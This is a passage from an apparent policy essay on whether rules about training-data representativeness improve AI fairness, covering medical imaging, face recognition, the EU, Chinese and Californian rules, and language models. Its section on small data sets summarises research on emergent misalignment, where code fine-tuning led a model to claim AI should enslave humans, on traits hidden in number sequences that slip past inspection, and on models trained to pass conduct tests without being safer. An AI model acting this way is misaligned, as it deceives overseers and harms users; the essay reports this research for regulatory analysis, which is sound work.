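| Vendi score, MMD | Adding synthetic or altered images that change the score but add little information | Calculate the score on real, distinct records only |
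| Any comparison with a target population | Narrowing the stated purpose | Define the population by actual sales and use as well as by the instructions |

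## Whether representative data predicts how a model treats each group

Suppose the provider takes none of these shortcuts and spends a year photographing lesions on 800 new patients with dark skin. The training data then meets the required share and minimum count, and an auditor confirms both. Patients with dark skin benefit only if the retrained classifier also misses fewer of their cancers. That depends largely on why the classifier was missing them.

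### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a model's error on one group depends on its training data. With m records from the group and n records from everyone:

error on the group ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

- The own-group term, σ²/m^p, shrinks only when the developer adds records from that group. It covers what the model cannot learn from anyone else, such as how a melanoma's colour differs on dark skin. The constant σ² sets the size of the term and p sets how fast it shrinks.
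- The total term, τ²/n^q, shrinks when the developer adds records from any group. It covers shared lessons, such as how to find the edge of a lesion.
- The floor, δ, stays however much data the developer collects. Some lesions look the same in a photograph whether or not they are malignant.

The constants differ from task to task, and researchers estimate them by training many models on data sets of different sizes and mixes. For an illustration, take σ² = 1, τ² = 4, p = q = 0.5 and a floor of 5% for every skin tone. The classifier's error on dark skin would then be:

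| Training set | Dark-skin images | All images | Own-group term | Total term | Floor | Error on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 200 | 10,000 | 7.1% | 4.0% | 5% | 16.1% |
| Plentiful images deleted to match the population | 200 | 2,000 | 7.1% | 8.9% | 5% | 21.0% |
| 800 new images of light skin added | 200 | 10,800 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 5% | 15.9% |
| 800 new images of dark skin added | 1,000 | 10,800 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5% | 12.0% |

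The set with deleted images has a perfect PSI of zero but the worst error. The 800 photographs of dark skin cut the error by 4 points, while 800 of light skin barely change it.

For a fixed number of images, the formula also gives the mix with the lowest average error over the whole population. Rolf and colleagues prove that if the constants are the same for all groups, this mix gives small groups at least their population share, and usually more. In the example, the best 10,000 images would include about 1,570 of dark skin, where a proportional set has 1,000. At the proportional mix, adding a photograph of dark skin lowers the average error more than adding one of light skin, even though fewer patients benefit. Moving to the best mix lowers the average error only from 10.64% to 10.61%, but it lowers the error on dark skin from 12.2% to 11.5%. A regulator could therefore require more than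 a proportional share for a small group with almost no increase in error for anyone else.

The researchers tested the formula on five data sets, changing the mix of two groups while holding the total fixed. The average error stayed nearly flat across a wide range of mixes and often rose steeply only when one group almost disappeared, but the error on each group could change considerably. One data set contained photographs of skin lesions, grouped by whether the patient was at least 55. For the older patients, only photographs of older patients helped, and the estimated p was 0.20, so halving the error takes 32 times as many photographs. For the younger patients, everyone's photographs helped. In the three data sets without images, the total term shrank faster than the own-group term. In one of these, used to predict income, the estimated p for women was 0.018, so doubling the number of women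 would reduce their own-group term by about 1%.

These estimates are too unstable to put into a regulation. In one trial the team used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to recommend the mix of two genres for a set of 40,000. Over ten repetitions the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

The formula also assumes that more data never hurts, but this was false for the skin-lesion images. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the ROC-AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on lesions from the other studies. A provider that bought such a collection to reach a required count could make its classifier worse. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a case study on intensive-care patients, treats adding each outside source as a choice that depends on whether it raises accuracy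 for the group that needs help.

### When more of a group's data helped

The clearest experiment on sex imbalance comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues. They trained a network to detect 14 chest diseases from X-rays, using training sets of 48,568 images in which the share of women was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each sex had the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in results could not come from one sex being sicker. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and confirmed the main result with two other network designs and a second X-ray collection.

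Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even at a 25/75 mix, the average result for the minority sex was significantly worse than with a balanced set. That minority had about 12,000 images, far more than any minimum discussed so far, so the data set would have passed a rule that only counted images. Balancing the data did not worsen results for either sex. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did as well on women as one trained only on women, although it had seen half as many of them.

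Evidence from face recognition supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The main problem was false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people. In good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and the rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. A number of algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, and some made fewer false matches on them than on white faces.

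The explanation may be that Chinese developers trained on more Chinese faces. Grother and colleagues did not see the training data, so they used the developer's location as a proxy for it. They also did not investigate causes, a point NIST repeated when it announced the results. A developer in China might also have tuned and tested its product on Chinese customers. The finding matters to a regulator because it shows that the usual gap is avoidable, but it does not show that a rule on the make-up of training data would remove the gap.

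### When balance was not enough

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) looked for stereotypes in models instead of gaps in accuracy. The study used two collections of everyday photographs, one labelled with objects and the other with activities. In the activity set, women appeared cooking twice as often as men. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on it exaggerated this difference, predicting cooking for women three times as often as for men.

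To measure this exaggeration, the team trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 67.7% of the time using the object labels and 70.5% using the model's predictions. Because gender is harder to guess from a less accurate model's predictions, the team compared the second figure with the 60.5% expected from labels containing the same number of random mistakes. The 9.9-point difference is the bias that the model added.

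The researchers then removed photographs until every object appeared equally often with men and with women. After that, gender could be guessed correctly from the labels only 53.2% of the time, close to chance, but the model still added 10.4 points. In the activity set, the amount the model added rose from 20.5 points to 21.6. Balancing also cut the object set from 22,826 training photographs to 6,156, and the model's overall accuracy score fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

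The researchers suspect that traits nobody labelled cause the added bias. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A model can learn to associate children with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training set. An inspector who counted the men and women under each label would find equal numbers. Penalising the model during training for keeping information about gender cut the added bias by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

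Balanced training data also failed to equalise accuracy in a face recognition experiment. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained models on 89 mixes of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces (the data set's own categories). Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. They then tested the models on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group, asking whether both photographs in a pair showed the same person.

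| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, about 23% of each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |

The variance measures how far the four accuracies are from their average, so the slightly unbalanced mix was fairer without lowering overall accuracy. The exact proportions deserve little weight, because a similar mix with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2. A more telling result is that Caucasian faces scored highest in every mix near the balanced one, even when they made up only a fifth of the people.

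With the best of the four methods the team tried, a model trained only on Asian faces recognised 71.8% of Asian pairs correctly, while one trained only on Caucasian faces recognised 76.4%. Faces filled more of the frame in the Asian training photographs than in the test photographs, and the researchers think this may have contributed. A count of photographs by group would not show this difference.

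In the same study, adding photographs of people already in the set nearly always helped more than adding the same number of photographs of new people. The task explains this result, so it doesn't undermine a rule that counts distinct patients. Face recognition software has to learn how one person's face varies from picture to picture. A fifth photograph of the same mole adds little for a skin classifier, because it has to learn how a disease varies from patient to patient.

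### When the label is wrong

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and choose them partly with software that scores their risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used tool on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital. At the score threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If the tool had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those enrolled automatically instead of 17.7%.

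The developer had trained the tool to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients at this hospital had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more, because unequal access to care means less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. This is label bias, in which the answers recorded in the training data are systematically wrong for one group.

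More data from Black patients would not have helped, because the tool would have learned more precisely how little the health system spends on them. The bias could have remained even if the data had scored perfectly on every measure of shares, coverage and diversity. The usual test of accuracy would also have missed the problem, because it compares predictions with the same spending labels. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, such a bias does not even show up as a high error floor.

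The classifier could have the same fault. In the Stanford test, dermatologists judging by eye missed 41% of the cancers on dark skin, a larger share than on light skin. If the provider's 1,000 photographs of dark skin include 100 cancers and doctors label them by eye, at that rate about 41 will be labelled harmless in the training data. A test set labelled the same way would mark the classifier correct when it repeated those mistakes.

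Whether a model learns an error that affects only one group depends partly on whether it can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes classifiers trained to recognise a patient's group across eleven combinations of medical data set and trait. Their scores ranged from 0.642, not far above guessing, to 0.986, almost perfect. A model that easily recognises a group can learn a separate rule for it, including one based on bad labels. Deleting the skin-tone column from a photographic data set would not prevent this, because the photographs still show skin tone.

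### Whether scarcity forecasts the benefit of more data

Experiments up to 2021 disagreed about whether a group's share of the training data matters, and nobody could say in advance when it would. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict this. They trained a model on a random part of a data set, then fine-tuned it on eleven sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% across the sets in ten-point steps. They did this for many traits in chest X-rays, skin-lesion images, online comments and handwritten digits, and repeated each run nine times.

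A larger share of the training data improved accuracy a lot for some groups and not at all for others. The X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when its fine-tuning data contained none of them as when it contained only them. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source collection when its training data included none of them.

The team tested three common explanations for which groups benefit: that they were scarce in the original data, that the model did badly on them at first, or that one diagnosis dominated among them. None consistently predicted the benefit. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, and the model did no better on them when their share rose. This is a problem for rules based on shares, which rely on the assumption that scarce groups are the ones that need more data.

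What did predict the benefit was how differently the model represented the groups internally. The researchers took the model's embeddings, compared two groups with the same diagnosis, and calculated the total variation distance between them. If a collapsed lung looks the same to the model in men and women, what it learns from men carries over to women, and the mix hardly matters. They also proved a limit for the case where a developer retrains only the model's last layer. If the distance is at most ε, two models trained on different mixes can differ in accuracy on a group by no more than:

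2ε + the difference in their overall accuracy

If the distance is 0.02 and the overall accuracies are one point apart, changing the mix of groups in the training data can change the accuracy on either group by at most 5 points. The relationship also held when the team retrained whole models, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. The effect of the mix was then up to ten times as strong.

The groups' images usually differed more because of equipment than because of differences between people. The team fine-tuned two large radiology models that other researchers had trained on over a million images each. Balancing the fine-tuning data by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 points, whereas balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

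That seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that the balance between the sexes mattered in chest X-rays. But the starting points differed. Their network had trained only on everyday photographs before the X-rays, so it learned almost everything about women's chests from their training set. A model already trained on a million X-rays may have learned enough about both sexes. If so, the data that a provider adds to a large general model will be less and less useful for predicting how the finished product treats each group.

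An inspector can't calculate this distance from the data set alone, because it depends on the model. It is also least reliable where it is most needed, because estimates from small samples tend to be too high and the provider has only 20 cancers on dark skin. Alloula and colleagues compared only two broad groups at a time and reallocated a fixed number of images, so they did not test what happens when a provider adds 800 new images. They also warn that companies could misuse the finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. For dark skin, DeepDerm's improvement after fine-tuning on a diverse set is a reason to expect that more photographs would help.

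### New hospitals and countries

Alloula and colleagues tested each model on data from the same source as its training data. A clinic that buys the classifier has different patients, cameras and referral habits. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most models did worse on data from other sources, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm in a 2019 international competition on skin images had a balanced accuracy (which gives each diagnosis equal weight) of 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set designed to resemble clinical practice more closely.

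The effect of a data set's make-up can also change when a model is used on images from a new source. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes classifiers trained on different mixes of sexes and ages. On images from the same source as the training data, results closely followed the mix, and models trained on a smaller share of men did worse on men and better on women. On outside images, overall performance was notably lower and the pattern changed. Results for women improved markedly, and the models trained on different age mixes did best on younger patients. A regulator who approved a mix because it gave equal results in the provider's own tests could not count on equal results in a clinic.

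Tables of facts about people, which inform many credit and welfare decisions, can behave similarly. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) tests predictions of anaemia in young children and compares results by the child's age and sex, the mother's education, household wealth, and whether the family lived in a town. In the 13 countries with enough data, accuracy was broadly similar across these groups within a country, with exceptions such as a gap between babies under six months and three-year-olds in Sierra Leone and Ghana. The choice of model mattered little. Accuracy varied more noticeably by country, which was a major source of variation. If a model performs poorly for everyone in a country, matching its training data to the population on sex and wealth would do little to help.

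One recent measure did predict where errors would occur. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to estimate how closely each patient at a new hospital resembles the patients in the development data. At every hospital, the model being tested performed markedly worse on patients who did not resemble them. These patients were a substantial share of the total at three hospitals and a small share at two others. The usual single average per hospital hid the difference in performance.

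This is the best support in the recent work for the idea behind Article 10, that a mismatch between the data and the patients causes errors. But the measure compares individual patients on all the features the model can detect, rather than comparing the shares of named groups. It also requires data from the new hospital, so a provider can't calculate it before choosing a customer. A clinic could calculate it from its own records and send the flagged patients to a dermatologist instead of the classifier.

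Few published studies of commercial radiology AI would let a buyer check how a product performs for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 of the studies, or 14%, reported results by sex, age or ethnicity, and the practice has not become more common in recent years. Buyers of face recognition have better information, because NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists how each algorithm's error rates vary by age, sex and race. Its table was last updated in March 2025.

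### Which causes a rule on data can reach

A model can perform worse on one group than another for several reasons, and the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were also under-represented in its training data. The shortage of data may explain that, but X-rays of very old patients may also be harder to read. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* lists other possible reasons why X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in some groups, including differences in how common the disease is, the labels, how hospitals take the images, and the score at which the software flags an image.

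Some cases are harder for a model because of how staff record them. In the NIST study, software comparing lower-quality photographs from border crossings more often failed to recognise people born in Africa and the Caribbean. In police photographs, taken under standard conditions, Black faces had the lowest rate of such failures. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality. Better cameras and lighting at the border might therefore close a gap that new training data would not.

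| Cause | What a provider would see | What a data-level rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Error on the group keeps falling as its records are added | Require a minimum number of distinct people from the group |
| Wrong labels | Labels disagree with an independent check, such as a biopsy, more often for one group | Require a sound source for labels and a check of them by group; counting records does nothing |
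| Harder cases | Error levels off above that of other groups although the labels are sound | Very little, except to require good-quality images; the provider may have to warn users or change the product |
| Changed setting | Error is higher at a new site than in the provider's own tests | Require data from the places of use; later changes need monitoring |

The provider can test for the first cause before it spends a year collecting photographs, by running the experiment suggested earlier on the ones it already has. With the invented constants used above, the error would fall from about 23% with 50 photographs of dark skin to 19% with 100 and 16% with all 200, which would suggest that more would help. If the error stayed at 16% throughout, collecting another 800 would probably waste money, and the provider should look at the images, labels and clinics instead. But with only 20 cancers on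 dark skin in its test set, the provider could easily mistake chance variation for a trend, so it may have to collect more test cases first.

Article 10 already covers more than the first row of the table. Paragraph 2 covers how staff labelled the data and what the data is assumed to measure, so an inspector could have relied on it to challenge the use of cost as a measure of sickness. Paragraph 4 covers where the system will be used. If a technical standard defined "sufficiently representative" only by shares and counts, each inspector would have to judge those two causes for themselves.

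If an authority finds too few photographs of dark skin, it should have a sample of the existing labels checked against biopsies before ordering the provider to collect more photographs. Otherwise the provider could spend a year adding 800 photographs with the same labelling errors, which would train the classifier to miss the same cancers more consistently.

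## Applying data rules to language models

The classifier has one task, three groups of patients and 10,000 photographs that an assessor could look through in four working weeks. A large language model is much harder to compare with a population. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. In later stages, called post-training, they adjust it with far fewer examples and with people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Other companies build the resulting general-purpose model into tools for anything from tutoring to screening job applicants.

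### Where the earlier steps strain

Article 10 ties data requirements to a system's purpose, but a model that drafts contracts in Warsaw and helps schoolchildren in Lagos has no single purpose. A regulator could define the population the data must represent as everyone who writes text, everyone who will use the model, or everyone the model will describe. The first definition gives journalists a lot of weight, and only the third includes people who never go online.

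Missing labels are another obstacle, because a web page rarely gives its author's age, sex or ethnicity. Software that guessed them would make the same kind of mistakes that turned 200 minority CVs into 650 in the earlier example. Language is the exception, because software can usually recognise it from the text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a breakdown by language for Meta's model. Of its 2 trillion training tokens, 89.7% were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Hindi, which around 600 million people speak, fell below the 0.005% needed to be listed. The software could not identify the language of another 8.4%, partly because some of it was computer code, and it is hard to say what population code should represent.

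A dataset this large can include a lot of text in a language without representing it in proportion to its speakers. Fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak English, so its share of the data is more than four times what proportional representation would give. German makes up only 0.17% of the 2 trillion tokens, but that is still 3.4 billion tokens, which would take one person about twenty years to read without sleeping.

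Sampling has the same strengths and weaknesses here as it did for the photographs. A random sample of 4,000 documents would estimate the share of English to within about one percentage point. But if documents in different languages are about equally long, only about seven would be in German, too few to judge what the German text is like.

### The EU's public summaries

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of every general-purpose model, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The provider must name the large public data sets it used and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content (smaller companies list fewer). It must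 also name any general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic training data.

The template requires much less information about representativeness. Providers describe the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones. They describe other traits of the data, such as regional or demographic ones, only where this is readily available, relevant and practicable. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The notice expressly exempts providers from disclosing the exact mix of sources.

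According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help copyright holders find out what kind of content developers used. The notice also aims, less prominently, to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and correct for gaps. The template hardly serves that aim, because a provider could truthfully write "English, German and Hindi" whether German made up 0.17% of the text or half of it.

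In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) tested how well providers fill in the template. They broke it into 242 checks, scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the scores by importance. In January 2026 they found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

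Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on these summaries, including through fines with the same general ceiling as those for breaching Article 10. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported an average grade of C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and none listed the domains they had scraped.

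By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. Of the 64 summaries it had graded, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best grades went mostly to smaller, open European projects. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the rise in summaries, but it has not yet made the largest providers' summaries very informative. The page also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

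These grades rate the documentation, not the data. A provider that trained its model entirely on English text could earn an A+ by describing that text clearly. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, comes closer to describing representativeness. Its developers used an optional field to explain that their data centred on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

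### China's pass marks

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 gives inspectors numbers to check. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the official registration and testing of generative AI services that can shape public opinion, and it sets these requirements for training data:

- Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a data supplier, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and may not train on data that fails.
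- For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- Software checks at least 10% of the data of each type, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
- Each language and each type of data must have several sources, and a provider that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

The sample of 4,000 is large enough to support a decision. A collection passes if the checkers find 160 or fewer bad items. If 5% of a collection were unacceptable, they would expect to find 200, and the chance of it passing would be about one in 500. A collection with 3% bad items would almost always pass.

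Nearly all of these rules concern content. The list of unacceptable material has 29 categories, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, privacy violations, and discrimination by gender, age or ethnicity. The standard therefore excludes text that demeans women over 60 but does not require any text written by them. The rule on sources comes closer to requiring representativeness, but a provider could meet it for Tibetan or Uyghur with two small websites.

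The standard does use the word "representative", with minimum counts, but applies it to the tools for testing a model. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. An inspector can enforce this coverage rule by counting the questions. The provider then puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear whether the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

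### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish documentation about the training data of generative AI systems that they offer to Californians, if the system or a substantial modification dates from 2022 or later (*Civil Code section 3111*). The law lists twelve topics for this documentation. Mondaq's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* gives examples such as the data's sources and owners, and the number and types of data points. None of the twelve is about the languages or groups of people that the data covers.

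In AB 2013, California's legislature replaced a duty to describe each data set with a duty to give a "high-level summary", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Developers may argue that a single summary of all their data is enough, though the firm thinks this arguably defeats the law's purpose. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. The AI company xAI sued on constitutional grounds to stop the state from enforcing the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the district court refused to suspend the law and that xAI appealed.

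| Rule | What it requires on representativeness | What it mainly governs | Figures an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | A description of languages; other traits only if readily available | Origin of the data | Share of scraped domains listed; size band |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Several sources for each language | Content of the data | 5% limit per source; 96% and 98% pass rates |
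| California, AB 2013 | Nothing | Origin, type and amount of data | None |

### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

The stricter duties of Article 10 apply when a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through such a case with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their hypothetical hiring tool sends CVs and job descriptions to another company's language model, which extracts the relevant facts and scores the candidates. The tool's provider does no training itself.

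Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into 488 questions for the provider to answer. They framed the questions on Article 10 around testing data, because the article covers only that data when a provider develops a system without training a model. On that reading, nobody has to show that the text used to train a model that judges CVs was representative. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, read the Act as applying the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems when a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system. Under Article 53, however, the model's developer has to provide only a summary of the training data. The hiring tool's provider would therefore be answering for data it doesn't have, and an inspector couldn't obtain that data from the provider under Article 74.

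Besides publishing the summary, the model's developer must give providers that build on the model high-level documentation, including where the data came from. The more detailed technical file is for the AI Office and national authorities. Under the Act, the two companies must agree in writing on what further information and access the provider needs, and the AI Office may recommend standard terms for these contracts. It had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. A start-up that depends on a large developer's model has little power to insist on better terms.

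The provider can still assemble its own test set. It can use the questions from Punzi and colleagues to check whether the set reflects the expected applicants by sex, age, disability, ethnicity and education, and whether it is large enough to give reliable results for each group. The provider can also submit invented CVs that differ in one trait and compare the scores, or remove a section of a CV to see how much the score depends on it. The results may go out of date when the developer updates its model. A provider that runs an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, can examine it more closely and keep using the same version.

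### Languages and opinions

Models perform worse in some languages than others. OpenAI machine-translated about 14,000 multiple-choice questions into 26 languages for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 answered 85.5% correctly in English, 84.1% in Italian, 76.5% in Icelandic and 62.0% in Telugu. More than 80 million people speak Telugu and fewer than half a million speak Icelandic, so the number of speakers does not predict the score. The Italian result suggests that much of what a model learns in English carries over to related languages, like the shared lessons in Rolf and colleagues' formula.

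Bad translations may have lowered some of these scores. But the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that a later model, tested on professionally translated questions, still scored about 92% in English, 85% in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba. OpenAI has not published how much of either model's training data is in each language, so outsiders cannot work out how many more Yoruba texts would be needed to close the gap.

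Opinions are harder to trace to a share of the data. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups, using a score based on the Wasserstein distance, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which was only pretrained, scored about 0.79 against the American public. Its descendant text-davinci-003, which was further trained on human ratings, scored about 0.70.

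The models without that later training best matched the opinions of people with lower incomes and moderate views. Those with it were closer to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Joe Biden, although the public was divided. The researchers noted that these groups resembled the contract workers who had rated answers for OpenAI. They did not test whether different raters would have produced different opinions, and the models date from 2022 or earlier. Even so, an inspector could not have told from the pretraining data alone which opinions the finished product would express.

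Adding languages does not necessarily add their speakers' views either. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that translating survey questions into another language did not reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of people who speak it.

### Small data sets with broad effects

Later training can change a language model's behaviour in ways that have no visible connection with the training content. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as a claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no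 such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the flaws for a class on computer security. That model did not become hostile. A rule that counted insecure code would have given the same result for both data sets. If each example held 500 tokens, the whole set would come to 3 million tokens, or 0.00015% of a pretraining set the size of Llama 2's, which is too small for any measure based on shares of the total to detect.

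Inspecting the examples one by one may not help either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the team started with a model that had learned harmful behaviour, some of that behaviour also passed to the copy, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

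The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. An auditor would therefore learn more from knowing which model generated the numbers than from reading them. The EU's template includes a question about which models generated synthetic data, but mainly for copyright and competition reasons.

Training a model on examples that closely resemble a test can also make its test score misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of their conduct. The models scored better on that test but no better on separate audits. Training models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas improved their conduct more widely, although the advice looked less like the test. A rule requiring safety examples to match the official test scenarios could therefore produce models that pass the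 test without being safer.

### Removing a body of knowledge

The best evidence that a rule on pretraining data could work comes from experiments that filter out dangerous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which software had removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models scored close to random guessing on questions about dangerous biology and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of biological threat text, the models were far more resistant than those protected only by later training.

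A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a question, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. Filtering also works only if the unwanted material is recognisable. Software can find documents about a particular virus, but it would not have found the preference for owls in the number sequences.

### Proportions, exclusions or disclosure

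Exclusion rules have the strongest support, provided that they name a specific body of knowledge and set a limit for it. An overall pass rate like China's would not be enough, because a collection in which 1% of the documents covered dangerous biology could still be 99% acceptable. A random sample of 4,000 documents would also almost certainly miss material that makes up one document in a million. An inspector would do better to run a filter over the whole collection, read what it flags, and test whether the finished model knows the subject.

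Disclosure would give hiring-tool providers and researchers facts they lack, though it doesn't improve a model by itself. The most useful addition to the EU's template would be the number of tokens in each language. Developers can count these with software, and the figures contain no personal data and reveal little about sources. Publishing them is clearly practicable, since Meta published the language shares for Llama 2, and the Swiss developers of Apertus reported that about 40% of its pretraining data was not in English. Disclosure should also cover the small post-training data sets in more detail than the large ones, because a few thousand examples can have broad effects.

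A proportional rule for all of a language model's training text has little support, since nobody can say which population the text should represent or label its authors. Such a rule might work for the people who rate a model's answers, because there are few enough of them to ask about their age, education and politics. However, political opinions are sensitive data under the GDPR, and the raters would have to volunteer them. China's standard already limits data labelling to people who have been trained and assessed, but it does not cover their views. Before a drafter set quotas for raters, someone would have to repeat the post-training with different groups of raters and measure whether the opinions in the model's answers change.

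## Choosing between rules on data, on process and on results

A shortage of photographs is only one reason the classifier may miss cancers on dark skin, and for a language model nobody can name the population that the training text should represent. Legislators could therefore leave the training data alone and regulate how developers work, require tests of how finished systems treat each group, or make companies pay for harm. A data-level rule would require the provider with 200 photographs of dark skin to collect more, while a process rule would require it to examine the shortage and document what it found. Outcome testing would measure how many cancers the finished classifier catches on each skin tone. Under liability, the provider would face no demand until a patient sued.

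### Rules on data and rules on process

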